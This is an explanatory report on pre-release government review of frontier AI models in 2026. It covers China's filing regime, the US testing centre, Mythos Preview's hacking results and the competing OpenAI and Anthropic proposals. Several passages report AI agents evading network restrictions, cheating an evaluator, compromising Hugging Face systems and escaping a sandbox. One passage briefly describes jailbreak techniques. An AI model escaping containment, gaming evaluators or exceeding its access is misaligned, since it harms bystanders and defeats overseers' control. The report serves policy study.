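# Government review of high-risk AI models before release, and how developers respond to it

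## What government review before release means

In a government review before release, a state body, or someone acting for it, examines a new AI model before the developer offers it to anyone outside the company. Officials may only test the model and tell the developer what they found, or the developer may need their approval to release it. The United States long relied on voluntary testing by a small office in the Commerce Department. Then, in May and June 2026, its government signed new testing agreements, set up a voluntary review by executive order and forced two models out of service after their release.

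Governments review models before release out of concern that a general-purpose model may help someone break into computer systems or build a biological or chemical weapon. In 2026, the concern about break-ins came first.

### Models, safeguards and the stages of a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model may lose that status within months as more capable ones appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) therefore defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for size or training computation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. This covers far more models, so a government must decide which meaning it intends before it can tell companies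 whether a rule applies to them.

Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with prohibited tasks. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these measures, such as by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of tasks, while a narrow one works only for a particular kind of request. Few safeguards hold against every narrow jailbreak, so a reviewer who finds one still has to decide how much it matters.

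Developers can also loosen the safeguards for chosen customers. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who face fewer blocking classifiers than ordinary users, according to its *Project Glasswing* page (2026). A developer can therefore release one model as several products with quite different risks.

A release usually happens in stages. The developer's own staff use the model first, sometimes for months. The developer may then give early access to trusted partners, outside organisations it has picked. The next stage is general access, which lets anyone use the model through an app or a paid programming interface while the model stays on machines the developer controls. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company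 Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A developer can shut down an online service within hours but cannot recall weights that others have copied, so a check before release is almost the only one that can prevent harm from an open-weight model.

### Four kinds of government involvement

In an advisory evaluation, the developer must hear or publish the test results but may decline to act on them. For example, under agreements made in May 2026, the AI testing centre at the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals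 would prevent the testers from measuring what the model can do. The agreements themselves give the testers no means of stopping a launch if they find something alarming.

Preclearance means that a developer may not release a model until an authority approves the release. China's system for public chatbots and similar services, described below, is the main working example.

A recall is an order that withdraws or restricts a model already on the market. For example, a US order in June 2026 took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service. A government can issue a recall without having reviewed the model before release.

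Governments can also limit who may use a model without deciding whether it may exist or be sold. In the spring of 2026, about 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the company wanted to add 70 more. The White House opposed the plan, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason concerns the government's own access to the model and has little to do with whether the model was dangerous.

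### China's filing system

China regulates generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video, through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government bodies issued the Measures jointly, and they took effect on 15 August 2023, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*. The lead body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

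An early draft of China's generative AI rules would have required every provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, according to a legal summary on Longterm Wiki. The final rules exclude technology that its owner does not offer to the public, and they require filing only for services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", in the translation used by Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Providers of these services must undergo a security assessment. They must also make two separate filings, one for the service through the CAC's provincial office and one for their algorithms with its central office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025,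 lists security requirements for training data, the model and the provider's protective measures.

Under China's rules in force in late 2026, a company that offers its own model must file it, and the national office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed needs only to register with the local office. In its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC counted 133 new filings and 224 new registrations for September and October. The totals to 31 October were 1,245 filings and 955 registrations.

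Filing seems to amount to preclearance, although the word suggests only handing in a form. The same notice requires every launched app to display the name of the filed or registered model it uses, together with a filing or launch number. A provider cannot display a number that the authorities have not issued, so the number is in effect a permit.

Unlike the reviews debated in the United States, China's filing requirement applies to services that could sway or mobilise the public, whether or not their models are near the frontier. The Measures would not cover a far more dangerous model that a company kept for its own engineers. Well over a thousand services have gone through the process in about three years, which shows that a state can run preclearance on a large scale. The Chinese system is weaker evidence about whether officials can judge the most capable models quickly and well, because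 the filing mainly tests other things.

### The agencies

The US Commerce Department founded its AI testing centre as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order by President Biden, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The heading of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described CAISI as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

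The third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It almost certainly follows from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST had put the new term on its AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the next day, and Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI by 12 October. Most of the events of 2026 happened while the centre was still called CAISI.

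Under either name, the centre's duties are to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead the government's unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By then the centre had lost two directors that year, one of them fired within days of being hired, and had stopped publishing its research.

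The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, contributes classified knowledge of how real attacks on computers work. It belongs to TRAINS, a task force CAISI convenes so that specialists from several departments can join the testing.

The Office of the National Cyber Director is a White House office that coordinates federal policy on computer security. Its head, Sean Cairncross, became directly involved in model testing during 2026. Around April, Lutnick invited him and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre. By October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and Kratsios. The news site The Information first reported this, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the report.

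The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, has the legal power to make a developer stop, which CAISI, also part of Commerce, lacks. The bureau was not set up to evaluate AI models. It decides which sensitive goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to foreign buyers. It can also send one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company needs an export licence for a stated activity.

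Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and publishes much of what it finds, unlike the American centre in late 2026. Its results on Mythos Preview were among the few independent measurements available when governments were forming their views of that model.

### From voluntary testing to a change of course

In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model above a set scale, but testing stayed voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later renegotiated these agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

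Trump revoked Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "examining and removing onerous regulations", as summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That December, he signed an order against state AI laws. The testing agreements remained in place throughout, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

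On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

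Anthropic gave the model to a group of trusted partners under the name Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models of this class to everyone.

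Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute gave officials evidence beyond the company's own claims. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a tier that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran the model on a simulated corporate network where a full takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

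Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models. Security specialists were calmer, and some thought the reaction overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Governments and large companies were "clamoring" for access to the model to learn what they would soon face, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Urwin (2026), in *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, also points to domestic political pressure from the coming midterm elections and from polls in which large majorities favoured testing before release.

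CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May. CAISI's practice of making such agreements dated from 2024, and these extended it to three more companies. DeepLearning.AI called the shift a sharp reversal, which is about half right. The real change was that a White House committed to deregulation was now discussing whether developers should need its approval.

### How far the evidence bears out the alarm

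On 11 June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of all the public evidence it could find. The review separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had treated as one: discovery (finding a flaw in software) and exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

The jump in exploit development was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests were too easy to show a difference.

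The evidence on discovering flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But the $100 million in credits meant that many more people had just started looking hard for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, heavily audited networking code that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

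An attacker needs both skills, so strong evidence on one of them justifies concern. Epoch AI expected general availability to force software makers to patch much faster or suffer more successful attacks. But its review appeared five weeks after the new testing agreements and nine days after the executive order. By then, officials had already changed course based on Anthropic's account, the British tests and whatever their own evaluators had told them in private.

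## Why a developer might ask the government to check its models

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a law that would let the US government block or reverse the release of his own company's models. Companies seldom ask for that. The case that Amodei made in *Policy on the AI Exponential* rests on a more general argument, parts of which people at OpenAI have also made:

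1. Some AI models can now cause severe harm to people who never chose to use them.
2. A company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, so voluntary restraint tends not to last.
3. The state has things that companies lack, such as secret intelligence about attackers, democratic authority and the power to bind every company at once.
4. An outside check on all the leading developers is therefore better for the public than leaving each company to its own judgement, and each company can bear it because its rivals bear it too.

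### Harm to people who are not customers

An attacker could use a model to break into the network of a hospital that has never dealt with the developer. Economists call this kind of harm to an outsider an externality. Because the harm doesn't fall on the developer's customers, the developer has little market incentive to prevent it.

For years Amodei did not think this justified binding rules. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He had seen this problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where 95% of the work of complying with a fixed list of requirements could easily go into things that turned out to matter little. Laws are much harder to revise than a company's own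 policy.

In 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. It supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. The plan was to gather evidence first, then use it to write narrower rules.

Amodei used to object that nobody should legislate before knowing what to test for, but Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time to do so. Public evidence largely supports him on hacking, at least for turning known flaws into working attacks. He also asked for mandatory testing for three other risks: biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. On biology, he wrote only that he believed the risks "may soon follow", so his old objection still has some force there.

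Evidence on loss of control came over the summer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July. The agents cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No human directed the individual steps. The incident fits the argument well because Hugging Face was a bystander. It is weaker support for pre-release review, because the harm happened while OpenAI was still testing, too early for an inspection just before launch to prevent it.

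### Why it is hard to hold back alone

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that might be dangerous. Each can wait for thorough tests or release its model immediately. The numbers below are invented and represent each company's total gain.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

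Developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by releasing whether B waits (8 instead of 6) or releases (3 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both release and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both waited.

If a law fines a company 4 for releasing an untested model, releasing while the rival waits brings 4 instead of 8, and releasing alongside the rival brings −1 instead of 3. Waiting is then the better choice in both cases, so both companies wait and get 6 each. Any fine above 2 would work, because a company gains 2 by releasing while its rival waits. With a smaller fine, it would still gain by releasing first. This may be why Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy page with the same title as the essay, calls for penalties tied to global annual revenue that rise with repeated violations.

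Companies face this choice repeatedly, which the table leaves out. If A could see that B hadn't waited, and responded by never waiting again, B would gain 2 once and lose 3 in every later round. Waiting would then be better for B even without a law, as long as B valued each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But this requires A to see what B is doing, and companies train their models in private.

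The numbers could also be wrong in a way that changes which policy is needed. Suppose a reckless launch scared off enough customers to cut the reward for jumping ahead from 8 to 5. Each company would then prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait too. The companies would need reliable information about each other more than they needed a regulator with a veto, so advisory testing might be enough.

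Companies' conduct has been mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This is as the table would lead us to expect, even from a company that advertises its caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company that pauses while the rest carry on could lose years of work "while the world is no safer". They also note that, by one estimate, Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and investors on that scale expect the company to move fast.

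Yet companies have held back on their own. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI itself dates a pause in training and testing its most capable models to September and says it came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was also short of computing power that month and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A pause in training is probably less of a sacrifice when paying customers need the same chips.

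So the premise is true in a weaker form than its supporters usually claim. A leading developer can stop for weeks or months, especially after an alarming incident of its own, but it is much less willing to promise in advance that it will stop while others continue.

### What the state can add

Intelligence agencies know things about real attackers that a company's testers can only guess at. A government can also set rules that bind every developer in its territory, and rivals may need its approval before they can slow down together. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He was presumably thinking of competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

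OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reached a similar view that month. He argued that AI laboratories cannot handle the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*. He wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. OpenAI's *Our principles* already allowed for periods when the company would have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

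Another reason is legitimacy, since nobody elected the people who run these companies and their decisions may affect everyone. But Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to hand over entirely to governments or to companies, and he wants any power to block a model to come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because a government can have the authority to check models without the competence to do it well. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The US testing centre's small budget and turnover of directors add to the doubt. To address the problem, Amodei proposes that private evaluators do the testing and that the government authorise and inspect them.

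Amodei's model for government review is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it and can ground the aircraft later. The comparison partly fits, because aircraft are useful but can kill people on the ground, and the industry has lived with compulsory approval for decades. But aviation regulators have a long record of investigated crashes, and they mostly check whether a machine will fail by accident. Much of the worry about AI is that people will misuse a model that works perfectly, and testers have no comparable record to learn from. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may come to look more like nuclear material than like aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

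### Could the companies agree on limits themselves?

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable the models themselves may become. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

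They favoured perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Both describe a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text.

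Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but he did not think a limit could be based on loss alone. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

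凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples, which are OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan also worried that a company could easily get around the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Another worry was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic had evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments had contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training,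 the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

This technical dispute bears on whether companies need an outside check. If a company can manipulate its own score, an agreement based on that score leaves every company with the same temptation as before. As Constantin points out, OpenAI's post also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the measure, which at least gives outsiders a number to argue about, but the criticism is fair when it comes to enforcement.

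### What a developer stands to gain

A developer might also want government checks out of self-interest. If it sells across the United States, it would rather follow one federal rule than a different one in each state. The usual way to achieve this is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. A draft bill of Anthropic's leaked in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have overridden.

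Developers may also want predictability. A company that has promised to pay for years of computing power needs to know when it can start selling, so a compulsory test with a fixed timetable may suit it better than a voluntary system in which an official can object at the last moment. If something goes wrong after a government agency has approved a model, the developer can also shift some of the blame to the agency, at least in public. Confidence in developers is good for business too, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thought a shift towards safety was worth the drawbacks because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

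Finally, a large developer might accept the cost of testing and security partly because a smaller one would struggle with it. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 1% for one that takes in $5 billion.

The argument for checks may still be right, since a rule can help both the public and the company that asked for it. But because the company stands to benefit, legislators should read its draft carefully.

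### Capture, marketing and racing

Critics of Anthropic often say it wants regulation in order to shut out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to serve itself. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, has long accused Anthropic of a capture strategy built on fear, according to 虎嗅网's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), which is itself very hostile to Amodei. Anthropic allegedly spends heavily on lobbying for state regulation that keeps newcomers out of the business.

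Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt most start-ups. They would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups fall far below these thresholds. OpenAI's leaders took a similar position in 2023, when they warned against applying such standards to technology "far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

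This answers the charge for small companies. It is a weaker answer for a challenger that has just grown large enough to threaten the leaders, because that is when the costs begin. A regulator would also have reason to be stricter with developers that publish their weights, since published weights can't be recalled.

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) also worries about concentrated power. He reads Amodei's essay as arguing that the leading developers should have an unusually strong gatekeeping role, although they don't bear the consequences of each use of their models. That seems to misread the essay, which would give the government the power to block models. Wang accepts strong controls on the most capable models and objects mainly to developers making the final decision about how a hospital or a bank uses them.

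Others suspect a sales pitch, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling buyers how powerful it is. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the June proposals would bring new accusations of this kind. Amodei answered that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that being open about them is part of his job. The outside tests of Mythos Preview are better evidence than his word, because they confirmed at least part of what Anthropic had said about the model. The warnings therefore had substance, though they were probably also good publicity.

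The timing of these appeals also looks bad. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no laboratory was good enough at aligning and monitoring its models to keep "scaling at maximum speed" for long. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Later that week, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headlined their report *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

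As the payoff table shows, a company that would prefer everyone to wait will still release a model if it expects its rivals to release theirs. Such a company would ask for a rule while continuing to release models, so doing both is not proof of insincerity. However, a company with no intention of slowing down could do the same.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The leader gains the most from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The two men are closer on that question than Karpf's subtitle, "Not Dario Amodei", suggests, because Amodei had asked for binding public rules in June, and the September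 plan called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's first step.

### How to tell sincere motives from strategic ones

A cynical company could publish the same essay as a sincere one, so steps that a company takes to its own disadvantage, before any law requires them, are better evidence of its motives. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whether or not its rivals did the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is an equally good reason to withhold them on safety and commercial grounds. It did give METR the right to tell readers about the redactions,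 which a company interested only in appearances would have been less likely to do.

Publishing internal figures is another small sacrifice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now made it. Some of those figures can be used to test a developer's promises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace, so if they stay the same after such an agreement, that will show the promise was empty.

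Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a named person who can say no, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI's pause goes some way toward meeting this standard, but its November proposal meets none of the conditions. They also weaken the common excuse that a company must wait for its rivals, because publishing who has the power to stop a model doesn't slow the company down at all.

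The clearest test of a company's motives may be whether it would still support its preferred bill if Congress kept the compulsory checks but removed the clause overriding state laws. A company that mainly wanted the checks, rather than relief from state laws, would probably still support it.

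## Advice or veto: what Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published, eight days apart, plans for compulsory checks on frontier models. Both plans would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect their model weights from theft and let outsiders assess their work. When a test goes badly, OpenAI would leave the release decision with the developer, while Anthropic would let a government agency act against the developer and have legislators decide how forcefully it could do so.

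Unlike a veto, advice leaves the developer legally free to release a model and changes only what people know about it. In the earlier example of two rival developers, each gained 2 by releasing while the other waited. Published advice removes that incentive only if the bad publicity lowers the developer's payoff by more than 2. With a veto, the legislature can set a legal penalty large enough to outweigh the gain.

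### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI set out its plan on 2 June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would first make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent body with its own legal powers, adequate funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release.

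CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the finished product. It would then recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The law would set a deadline for CAISI's review. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

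A developer that ignored a bad result would still face some pressure. Customers could read the findings, and victims could sue, since OpenAI opposes blanket immunity for severe harms. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to refuse frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation. A model released after a missed deadline might therefore lose government customers for a while, though the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

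OpenAI gave no date for the compulsory stage and did not say who would decide that CAISI was ready. In late 2026 the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, had lost several directors, and was clearly not ready. If Congress passed the plan but never funded it, the test would remain voluntary.

### Anthropic's plan

On 10 June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists these companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects dangerous models may take less computation to train in future,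 and suggests a threshold based on capabilities might then work better.

Developers would test for the four risks that Amodei named: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a report on those risks at least every six months. When they released a significantly more capable or less protected model, they would also publish a system card, which describes the model's tests, abilities and limits. Within six months of the law passing, each developer would have to start bringing in an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish its own opinion of the risks.

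The agency could step in if it found one of these violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

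Most items on the list concern whether someone competent checked the models. Only one, a finding of catastrophic risk, concerns how dangerous a model is, and that finding has to come from the developer or the evaluator. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, "in extreme cases", limits on models already in use.

Anthropic presents these measures as options. Policymakers could begin with a light version and strengthen it later, and they could add safeguards against overreach, such as requiring the agency to go to court. Two countries that adopt the framework could therefore end up with different powers, one with a veto and the other with little more than advice backed by fines.

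The framework is also less strict than Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification suggests. It requires regular evaluations but does not explicitly require each model to pass one before release. A developer that had a good review in March might release a stronger model in May with only a system card.

### One model under both plans

Suppose a large developer has finished a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it online. Neither company proposed a length for the evaluation, so suppose the law allows 30 days. Suppose also that legislators using Anthropic's plan require an evaluation of each major new model. In one case, the evaluator reports on day 25 that Heron can guide an amateur through taking over a hospital's network, even with the model's safeguards on. In the other, the evaluator has not finished by day 30.

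| | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious risk found on day 25** | | |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer, but the agency or a court can act against it |
| What the public can read | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | The evaluator's review and Heron's system card |
| Does Heron ship? | Yes, if the developer wants | It can, but releasing it unchanged is probably a violation |
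| **Evaluation unfinished on day 30** | | |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer, but the agency or a court can act against it |
| What the public can read | No completed findings | Heron's system card, without a completed review |
| Does Heron ship? | Yes, without penalty | It can, but releasing it is a violation |

After the day 25 finding, CAISI might recommend a stronger classifier or access for vetted customers only. The developer could still release Heron unchanged, with a paragraph explaining why it disagreed. OpenAI did not say whether the findings must be published before the model's release, so the hospital might learn of the danger on the day attackers get access.

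Anthropic's plan gives the developer a stronger reason to fix Heron first, but how strong depends on which remedies the legislature chooses. If it chose only fines, a rich company could pay and carry on. Even with every remedy, the agency could not prevent Heron's release if the proposal is read literally, because the finding of catastrophic risk must concern models "as deployed" and the ban covers "further" models. The agency could punish the release and restrict Heron afterwards. Legislators who wanted the veto that Amodei described would need to extend the wording to planned releases.

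The two plans differ more clearly when time runs out before an evaluation is finished. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluators' delay benefits the developer. Even a preliminary warning on day 25 might stay private, because the developer has to publish only the results of an evaluation. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer that still releases the model has either skipped a required evaluation or given the evaluator too little time.

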